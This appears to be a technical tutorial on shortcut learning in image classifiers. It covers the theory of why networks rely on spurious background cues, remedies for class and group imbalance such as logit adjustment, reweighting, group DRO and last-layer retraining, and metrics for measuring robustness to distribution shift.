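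$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \quad\text{while}\quad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

holds for every model that uses only the core feature. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the strength of the noise. The shortcut model memorises only the exceptions. The core model memorises a fixed share of all the examples, because the theorem assumes a core feature so noisy that it points to the wrong label at least 16% of the time. Under these assumptions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without any can stay below one quarter.

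The theorem assumes at least 100 exceptions, and at most one exception in 2,001 examples, so it applies only to training sets of more than 200,000 examples. The argument is still relevant to small datasets because it depends on the size of the model relative to the data, and a standard network trained on 80 pictures has a very large number of parameters per picture. But Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the model, and cutting the number of pictures might not have exactly the same effect.

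One of their results shows that a small training set can be an advantage. They removed pictures from the larger CelebA groups until all the groups were equal, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than any model trained on the full set. The number of blond men, the smallest group, stayed the same, but they now made up a quarter of the pictures instead of less than 1%.

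In the example with 80 leaves, suppose that blur or early symptoms make 10% of the leaves unreadable. A model that relies on the leaf must then memorise eight pictures, compared with four for a model that relies on the background. If every leaf is readable, the leaf model has nothing to memorise, so the amount of memorisation no longer explains why a network would rely on the background.

### Why a perfect cue can still lose

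Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study that easier case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They assume that the true cue predicts the label perfectly everywhere and that its distribution never changes. Within each class, the background is unrelated to the object's appearance. The background has only two values in training, $+1$ and $-1$, and is a separate input, so the model doesn't have to disentangle it from the object.

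In the simplest such task, the true cue is also a single number equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes, then does not use the background at all. It depends only on where the points lie, so one exception of each kind is enough to fix its position. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why real training departs from this ideal.

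They call one of them geometric skew. Real leaves vary, and some are harder to classify than others. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit the training set from the true cue alone grows with the number of images. Fitting 80 leaves by their lesions therefore takes a larger norm than fitting four. A model can save norm by using the background for the 76 ordinary pictures and the lesions mainly for the exceptions. If $\rho$ is the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for all the pictures, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ that the max-margin classifier puts on the background satisfies

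$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

A weight near 1 is enough to turn a barely correct answer into a wrong one when the background flips. The bounds are informative when $\rho$ is close to 0 or 1 and loose in between. If the norm grew with the square root of the number of pictures, for example, $\rho$ would be $\sqrt{4/80} \approx 0.22$ and $w_{\text{sp}}$ could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 3.5. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how the norm grows but did not explain why.

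The other reason, statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so the first step follows the average example. If the background agrees with the label with probability $p$, this step moves the background weight in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. With 95% agreement that is 0.9, almost as large as the step of 1 for a perfect cue. Later steps reverse this, but the steps shrink as the loss falls. After training time $t$, the background's influence relative to the true cue is at most of order

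$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

Halving this bound requires squaring the training time.

To isolate the second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the points lie, so they cannot create geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced one, for both digits and photographs.

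Both analyses treat the true cue as no harder to learn than the shortcut. In practice, a lesion may cover a few pixels while the background fills most of the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a cue's availability as how easily a model can extract it, and reports that common vision networks can rely on a highly available cue more than its predictive value justifies.

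LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, connect shortcut learning to the amount of data. In their model, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, which neither input reveals alone, while a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. A small network sees fresh examples at every step, so longer training also means more data. The network learns the shortcut first. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network still gets nearly all of them wrong after about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without a shortcut. With a fixed share of exceptions, such as 5%, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, although it doesn't forget the shortcut.

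### Equal scores and different models

The arguments so far concern a consistent pull towards the shortcut, but chance also matters more with few images, because many different models fit the training set equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar ID accuracy. The toy model with one constant background was an extreme case because $u = 0$ and $u = 5$ fitted its training pictures equally well. D'Amour and colleagues also note that a learning problem is inherently underspecified when a model has more parameters than data points.

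Researchers trained fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

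They found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training set than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check indicated that its smaller size was unlikely to explain the extra variation ($p = 0.007$).

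Underspecification explains the spread in accuracy between these models but little of their average drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy by 56 points, and a lucky random seed would recover only a few of those. The experiments used large training sets, so they show that plentiful data doesn't remove the problem, but not how much worse it becomes when data is scarce.

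### What more pictures of the same kind can repair

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) varied the training data for networks that learned to estimate the ratio between two bars in a chart. The researchers generated 60,000 training images from 28 distinct ranges of ratios, then cut the number of ranges to 14, 7 and 3. With fewer ranges, the average error rose and repeated runs became less consistent. Ranges spread evenly across the scale gave more stable results than randomly chosen ones, especially when there were few. Synthetic bar charts are far simpler than photographs, but researchers can reduce their variety without reducing the number of images.

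Experiments with photographs gave similar results. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of images separately from the variety of attributes and combinations in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Accuracy on new combinations depended on variety, not just on the number of images. *SpurLens* (2025) reports tests with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the features of a frozen pretrained model. Larger training sets tended to raise accuracy, but misleading cues still had an effect, which varied greatly in size between classes.

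More images can still reduce reliance on a shortcut if they help a model learn the true cue. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes an experiment that used 100 positive examples from the Camelyon17 tissue patches. The shortcut was a hospital cue, present in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Adding a moderate number of negatives raised the average accuracy across groups and reduced reliance on the cue. With 30 negatives for every positive, accuracy fell back because the classes had become too uneven.

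In the leaf example, collecting more pictures of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. Suppose that the team can collect unlimited pictures with the same 95% link between background and label, that the background and the leaf each point to either "healthy" or "diseased", and that the two cues err independently within each class. If the model reads the leaf correctly 90% of the time, the background is right in 68% of the cases where the cues disagree. The most accurate classifier on such pictures therefore always follows the background. It scores 95% in distribution and 5% when the link reverses, and more data only makes training more certain to find this classifier. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy.

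If the model learns from extra pictures to read 98% of leaves correctly, the leaf is right in 72% of disagreements, and the most accurate classifier follows the leaf and scores 98% under all three links. More pictures of the same kind can therefore improve robustness when they make the true cue more reliable than the shortcut, although the two skews may still slow or prevent this change. If every picture has the same background, $u$ stays undetermined however many pictures are added on that background, even if the model reads every leaf correctly.

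## Class and group imbalance, and reweighting as a remedy

A developer can correct for an imbalance in a training set by changing how much each image counts during training, or by adjusting the model's predictions afterwards. Adding more images in the same proportions leaves the imbalance in place. Which correction works depends on whether the imbalance is between classes or between groups within a class.

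### What overall accuracy hides

In the invented leaf counts from earlier, the "uneven classes" set has 1,900 healthy leaves and 100 diseased ones. The "uneven groups" set has 1,000 leaves in each class, but 950 of the healthy ones come from the station and 950 of the diseased ones from the farm. The table shows how two useless classifiers score on new pictures with the same proportions.

| Set | Classifier | Overall accuracy | Mean accuracy per class | Worst-group accuracy |
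|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven classes | Always answers "healthy" | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Uneven groups | Uses only the background | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Averaging accuracy over classes shows the first classifier's failure but not the second's, because the second gets 950 of every 1,000 leaves right in each class. Only counting by group shows that it misclassifies every healthy farm leaf and every diseased station leaf.

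The Waterbirds dataset has both class and group imbalance. Its training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and within each class the usual background outnumbers the unusual one by 19 to 1. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on these images. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% when each group was weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Under that weighting, a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

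### Correcting for changed class frequencies

If only the class frequencies change, Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{dep}}(y)$ be the frequency of class $y$ in training and in deployment. A model trained in the ordinary way estimates

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,\pi_{\text{train}}(y).$$

Dividing by the old frequency and multiplying by the new one gives

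$$p_{\text{dep}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{dep}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}.$$

Suppose that 95% of the training leaves are healthy but only 50% of the leaves in deployment are, and that the model gives a leaf a 0.20 probability of disease. Adjusting for the new class frequencies gives $0.20 \times 0.50/0.05 = 2.00$ for the diseased class and $0.80 \times 0.50/0.95 = 0.42$ for the healthy class. Rescaling these values to add up to one gives a disease probability of $2.00/2.42 = 0.83$, so the prediction changes from "healthy" to "diseased".

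A network computes its probabilities from raw class scores called logits, $f_y(x)$, which work on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by a frequency therefore means subtracting its logarithm. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the class with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y).$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the Bayes correction for equal deployment frequencies. It minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates, if the model's probabilities are accurate. Networks are often overconfident, so Menon and colleagues let developers tune $\tau$. For other deployment frequencies, the developer adds $\log \pi_{\text{dep}}(y)$. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes an earlier method, LADE, that uses the test set's label frequencies in this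 way.

Menon and colleagues tested the correction on long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the pictures. The correction with $\tau = 1$ cut the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many pictures as its rarest. It cut the error from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They also built the offset into the training loss by adding $\tau \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y)$ to each logit during training and leaving it out afterwards. This version did slightly better, with errors of 22.3% on CIFAR-10 and 33.6% on iNaturalist.

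A developer shouldn't correct for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an experiment on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 that combined two such corrections, logit adjustment and class-balanced sampling. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

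A model's bias towards common classes may not match the class counts in its training data, especially if training already included some rebalancing. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore divides the model's predicted probability for each class by the average probability the model gives that class. This added 0.2 to 1.7 points of accuracy to a range of existing methods on long-tailed ImageNet and iNaturalist.

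### When each class no longer looks the same

The derivation uses the same $p(x \mid y)$ for training and deployment. In other words, diseased leaves must look the way they did before, and only their number may change. A move from grey boards to a farm breaks this assumption, and so does a change in the mix of groups within a class, because

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_a p(x \mid y, a)\,p(a \mid y).$$

The two classes in the "uneven groups" set are already equally common. If they are equally common in deployment too, the correction multiplies every probability by one, so the model relies on the shortcut as much as before.

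Rare classes cause trouble even when the assumption holds, because a few pictures may not show reliably what the class looks like. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) makes this objection to logit adjustment. In the contest described in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), the most common species had 6,472 pictures and the rarest had five. With $\tau = 1$, logit adjustment multiplies the odds of the rarest species against the most common by nearly 1,300, which also amplifies any error in what the model learned from those five pictures. The contest scored entries by macro-F1, so ignoring rare species would also have lowered an entry's score.

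### When the deployment frequencies are unknown

The corrected probability depends heavily on the assumed frequency of disease. For the leaf with a probability of 0.20, it is 0.05 if 1% of the leaves in deployment are diseased, 0.54 if 20% are, and 0.83 if 50% are. The prediction changes from healthy to diseased at about 17%.

The correction needs no retraining, so a developer can release the model with its original probabilities and let each user supply a frequency. A rough estimate may be enough. For example, a farmer who is sure that fewer than one leaf in ten is diseased gets the same answer for this leaf whatever the exact figure. But frequencies can vary greatly between places, and one species may account for most of the pictures from a single camera trap. Unlabelled pictures from deployment can help users estimate these frequencies. Such pictures are also often used to recompute a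 network's batch-normalisation statistics, but this can do harm when class frequencies differ.

Without an estimate of the class frequencies in deployment, people usually assume they are equal. Menon and colleagues point out that the best classifier for balanced error is the same whatever the class frequencies, as long as the appearance of each class doesn't change. But assuming equal frequencies causes false alarms. If 5% of deployment leaves are diseased, as in training, and the model's probabilities are accurate, the corrected model labels every leaf that scored 0.20 before correction as diseased, although 80% of those leaves are healthy.

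### Resampling and loss weighting

Developers can also rebalance during training in three common ways. Subsetting discards pictures at random until every class is as small as the smallest. Upsampling keeps all the pictures but draws from each class equally often, so pictures from rare classes come up repeatedly. Loss weighting multiplies the loss on each picture from a rare class, for example by 19 in a set with a 95:5 split. Upsampling and loss weighting are equivalent on average.

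All three methods need only class labels to balance classes, but to balance groups they also need a nuisance-attribute label for every training image. Group weighting on Waterbirds makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

Balancing the classes can make a group imbalance worse. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that class subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Subsetting cuts the landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. It improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the only small group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. Subsetting keeps all the blond men and raises their share.

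Class upsampling and weighting failed differently on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy collapsed over a long training run and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the network overfitted the blond men, meaning it learned those particular pictures instead of what they have in common. They propose a compromise that first discards enough pictures to reach a milder class ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the rest. Its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting.

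Both approaches have problems when the smallest group has only five pictures. Group subsetting would leave 20 pictures in a set with four groups. Upsampling would show the network the same five pictures repeatedly, and a large network can memorise them. Subsetting is more attractive when the smallest group is small only relative to the others. In their 2020 experiments on model size, Sagawa and colleagues could discard over 96% of CelebA and still have more than a thousand pictures in each group.

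### Why weights can lose their effect

Weighting matters when a model has to make mistakes somewhere, because the weights then decide which mistakes are cheapest. A network that can fit every training picture faces no such choice. Let $m$ be the margin of a training picture, the score of its correct class minus the score of the other class. For a large margin, the usual loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

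$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ from the margin. Gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making all the margins larger, and a fixed 2.9 matters less as they grow. For linear models, training tends towards the max-margin classifier, which doesn't depend on the weights. Overconfidence similarly weakens logit adjustment, since an offset of 2.9 can't change the answer when two logits differ by 20.

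Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on real networks. They trained a network to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test pictures that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), the effect had disappeared for most weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test picture's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in random seed. This comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes some of the random disagreement.

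They also removed pictures from one class and then used weights to compensate. The removal clearly shifted the balance of predictions and the weights didn't restore it, so the network responded more to which pictures were present than to how heavily they were weighted.

An L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ are the network's parameters, restored some of the effect of the importance weights. That fits the explanation, since penalising large parameters stops margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't penalise large parameters and didn't help. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found, on CIFAR-10,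 that L2 preserved the influence of the importance weights and dropout did not.

The other way to keep the weights effective is to stop training early, and many developers stop long before the effect disappears. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune that model for three or four. A practical objection remains, because the strength of the correction now depends on the penalty or the stopping time as well as on the weights, and the derivation of the weights provides no way to set either.

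### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights aim at one assumed deployment mix. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims at the worst mix of the known groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training pictures, it looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

The loss on any mix of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Keeping the largest group loss low therefore protects against every mix, though not against a background that no group contains. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues raises a group's weight when that group's loss is high, and uses the current weights in each training step. It needs a group label for every training image but none in deployment. If only the class frequencies are uncertain, the classes can serve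 as the groups.

Group DRO has the same problem as weighting when the network fits all the training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA. The table shows the results when Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger L2 penalty or stopped training early.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
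|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Such restraints on fitting, known as regularisation, made ordinary training worse. A regularised network can't fit every training picture, and under ordinary training it fails to fit the rare ones. The penalties were unusually strong, at 1,000 and 10,000 times the default.

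Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The term is larger for smaller groups, so training focuses more on them, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The term would be more than three times as large for a group of five as for a group of 56, but more emphasis on five pictures can't make them more varied.

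After similar tuning, group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA's, while group upsampling scored 88.0% and 83.3%. The standard errors are between one and three points, so the advantage over simple balancing is modest and not firmly established. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, that balancing classes or groups matched specialised methods. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. Choosing between models this way is hard for a team with few rare pictures. If the smallest held-out group has five pictures, each one changes the group's accuracy by 20 points, which is too coarse for choosing a penalty or a stopping time.

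### Retraining only the last layer

A network may learn to recognise the bird and still rely too much on the background when classifying it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may account for much of its ability to recognise birds.

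Their remedy is to train the network in the ordinary way, then replace only the last layer with a new one fitted on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Only the held-out images need group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies from their comparison, which includes results from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
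| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Group subsetting | All training pictures | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | All training pictures | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out pictures | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Ordinary training scores 15 points higher on Waterbirds here than in Sagawa and colleagues' run with standard settings, so differences of two or three points between the remedies mean little. Retraining also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%.

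Most of the benefit of last-layer retraining appears to come from the balance of the held-out pictures. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority pictures from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set. Retraining brought a clear gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Splitting an imbalanced collection in two and retraining on the second part is therefore unlikely to help. They also analyse a variant for data without group labels, which gives extra weight to held-out pictures that the first model gets wrong. This favours rare groups, but it would also favour mislabelled pictures.

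If the smallest group has five held-out pictures, a balanced set of four groups has 20, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues reduce overfitting with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and by averaging ten fits with different random subsets of the larger groups, but all ten fits share the same five rare pictures. Retraining the last layer also can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that this sometimes happens, and that retraining on features from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

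### Tuned ordinary training and unknown test frequencies

Much of the apparent benefit of special methods for class imbalance may come from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) trained every method with the same carefully tuned routine, which included small batches, strong augmentation and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty). The table shows accuracy on two long-tailed benchmarks with a 100:1 imbalance ratio and on two medical datasets, one of skin lesions and one of diabetic eye disease.

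| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary training | 84.9% | 47.7% | 95.1% | 89.1% |
| Loss weighting | 81.8% | 42.1% | 94.7% | 88.4% |
| Resampling | 82.1% | 42.8% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| Best earlier specialised method | 85.1% | 47.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |

Weighting and resampling did worse than no rebalancing, and the best specialised methods gained at most half a point. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute the differences to overfitting on rare classes, which agrees with LaBonte and colleagues' observations on CelebA. Shwartz-Ziv's group then added an extra training objective and stronger regularisation for rare classes, and reached 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.2% on skin lesions. Methods' scores on CIFAR-10 correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with their scores on the real-world datasets.

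Their comparison did not include logit adjustment. The tuned baseline reached 84.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than the 80.9% that Menon and colleagues reached with the best possible $\tau$, but it used a much larger network. The two figures therefore don't show whether a tuned network would still gain from logit adjustment. The study also concerns class imbalance, not group imbalance, and a well-tuned network can still rely on an image's background.

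The four benchmarks had balanced test sets, so every class was known to be equally common at test time. When class frequencies are unknown, which of two models is better may depend on them. Suppose model A misclassifies 2% of healthy leaves and 40% of diseased ones, and model B misclassifies 10% and 12%. If a share $q$ of the leaves is diseased, A's error is $0.02 + 0.38q$ and B's is $0.10 + 0.02q$, so A is better when fewer than 22% of leaves are diseased. B scores better on a balanced test and by group DRO's worst-case criterion, even though A would make fewer errors on a farm where disease is rare.

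Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, look for a middle course by combining the predictions of several trained models. The developer sets an acceptable loss $t$ at some reference frequencies $q_{\text{ref}}$. The method then chooses the combination with the smallest $\kappa$ such that, for all frequencies $q$,

$$\sum_y q_y r_y \le t + \kappa\, D(q, q_{\text{ref}}),$$

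where $r_y$ is the combination's loss on class $y$ and $D$ measures how far $q$ is from the reference. Loss may therefore rise as the frequencies move away from the reference, but as slowly as possible. The developer doesn't have to guess how large the change will be, but does have to choose $t$ and the reference. The method outperformed group DRO and other robust baselines when Cetinkaya and colleagues shifted the label frequencies. Those tests used text, so its value for long-tailed image collections is still an open question, and like the Bayes correction it assumes that each class looks the same in deployment as it did before.

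## Measuring robustness to a shift

To test whether a remedy such as reweighting makes a model more robust, a developer needs test images from conditions absent from its training data, a score that separates robustness from general accuracy, and enough test sites to tell a real improvement from luck.

### How the split decides the answer

The unit that a developer assigns to one side of the split determines what the test measures.

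| Unit kept on one side | What training and test pictures still share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Single picture | Bursts, individual leaves, sites | Accuracy on a mixture of near-copies and new pictures |
| Burst or date | Sites and cameras | Accuracy on new pictures from familiar sites |
| Site, hospital or contributor | Region, labelling rules | Accuracy at new sites of a similar kind |

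iWildCam has used both of the first two splits for its in-distribution test. Its first version in WILDS divided the training cameras' pictures at random, and the next version divided them by date. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two. Under the random split, fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but very different scores at new cameras, so the ID test hardly distinguished good models from bad ones. The relation was much closer under the split by date. Some training settings also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. Even the split by date leaves some near-copies, mostly empty frames from the same camera at similar times of day.

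Many archives don't record which pictures belong to the same burst. Fergus could recover this information from filenames for only 38% of a British camera-trap archive, so he also compared the pictures themselves. He linked two pictures if a pretrained network gave them nearly identical features (a cosine similarity of at least 0.92). A similarity of 0.80 was enough if the pictures' 64-bit codes for coarse appearance also differed by at most two bits. The code was unreliable by itself because dark or overexposed frames often look alike. He kept all the pictures in each linked chain on the same side of the split. Afterwards, 16% to 18% of the held-out pictures still had the same camera framing as a training picture, though with different content.

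The resulting classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.991 on held-out animal crops. The full system scored 0.850 on a separate set of pictures from a citizen-science project. The second score also reflects errors in finding the animal, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

Collecting test pictures separately doesn't guarantee that they are new. Fergus compared files byte by byte and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 citizen-science pictures (4.8%) were already in the archive, 954 of them in the training set. The copies came from 25 of the 51 contributors. He removed every sequence that contained a copy and computed the score of 0.850 on the remaining 20,212 pictures. He also reported results for 1,850 pictures from the 26 contributors with no copies, since the others might have supplied training pictures from the same cameras. His search would have missed any copy that someone had resized or saved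 again.

### What each score conceals

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop from ID to OOD accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop, but the second is slightly more accurate under the shift. A classifier that guesses at random has no drop, so the drop is only informative alongside the accuracies themselves.

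Macro-F1 prevents common classes from hiding failures on rare ones, but a few pictures can change it considerably. Fergus's citizen-science set has 14 species, one of which, muntjac deer, appears in just three pictures, all from one sequence. His classifier got all three wrong. Those pictures make up 0.015% of the set, but without muntjac, the classifier's macro-F1 would have been 0.915 instead of 0.850.

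Macro-F1 can also fall when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a model finds 90% of diseased leaves and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If half the leaves are diseased, its precision for disease is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.92. If only 5% are diseased, false alarms outnumber correct detections, so precision falls to 0.49 and F1 to 0.63. Comparing macro-F1 between a laboratory and a farm therefore mixes the effect of new backgrounds with that of new class frequencies.

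Worst-group accuracy can reveal a failure that both averages hide, but only in groups that someone has recorded, and small groups can make it too low or too high. If ten groups each have 20 test pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 66%, because it is the minimum of ten results that vary by chance. Choosing the model with the best score can instead inflate worst-group accuracy. If a group has only two test pictures, a model that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models whose errors are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will score 100% on the group.

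*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem in datasets that, with one exception, had only two pictures in each minority group. Accuracy averaged over groups was much higher on the validation data, which the researchers used to choose models, than on the test data. On datasets with more complex shortcuts, this validation accuracy sometimes pointed to the wrong training settings.

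### Effective and relative robustness

More accurate models usually do better under a shift as well, so a higher OOD score may only reflect better general accuracy. Taori and colleagues separate the two by estimating the OOD accuracy that an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would have. They take a set of standard models, plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy and fit a straight line after transforming both with

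$$\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. If the fitted line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the expected OOD accuracy at ID accuracy $x$ is

$$\beta(x) = \sigma\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the transform. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above this baseline:

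$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1. An ID accuracy of 80% has a logit of $\ln 4 = 1.386$. Subtracting 1 gives 0.386, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 59.5%. A model with 80% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy therefore has an effective robustness of 5.5 points.

On the same line, the expected drop is 23 points for a model with 50% ID accuracy, 13 points at 90% and 7.5 points at 95%. The drop shrinks as ID accuracy rises, even though all these models have an effective robustness of zero.

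Relative robustness measures what an intervention does to a particular model. If $f'$ is the model after the intervention and $f$ the model before it,

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

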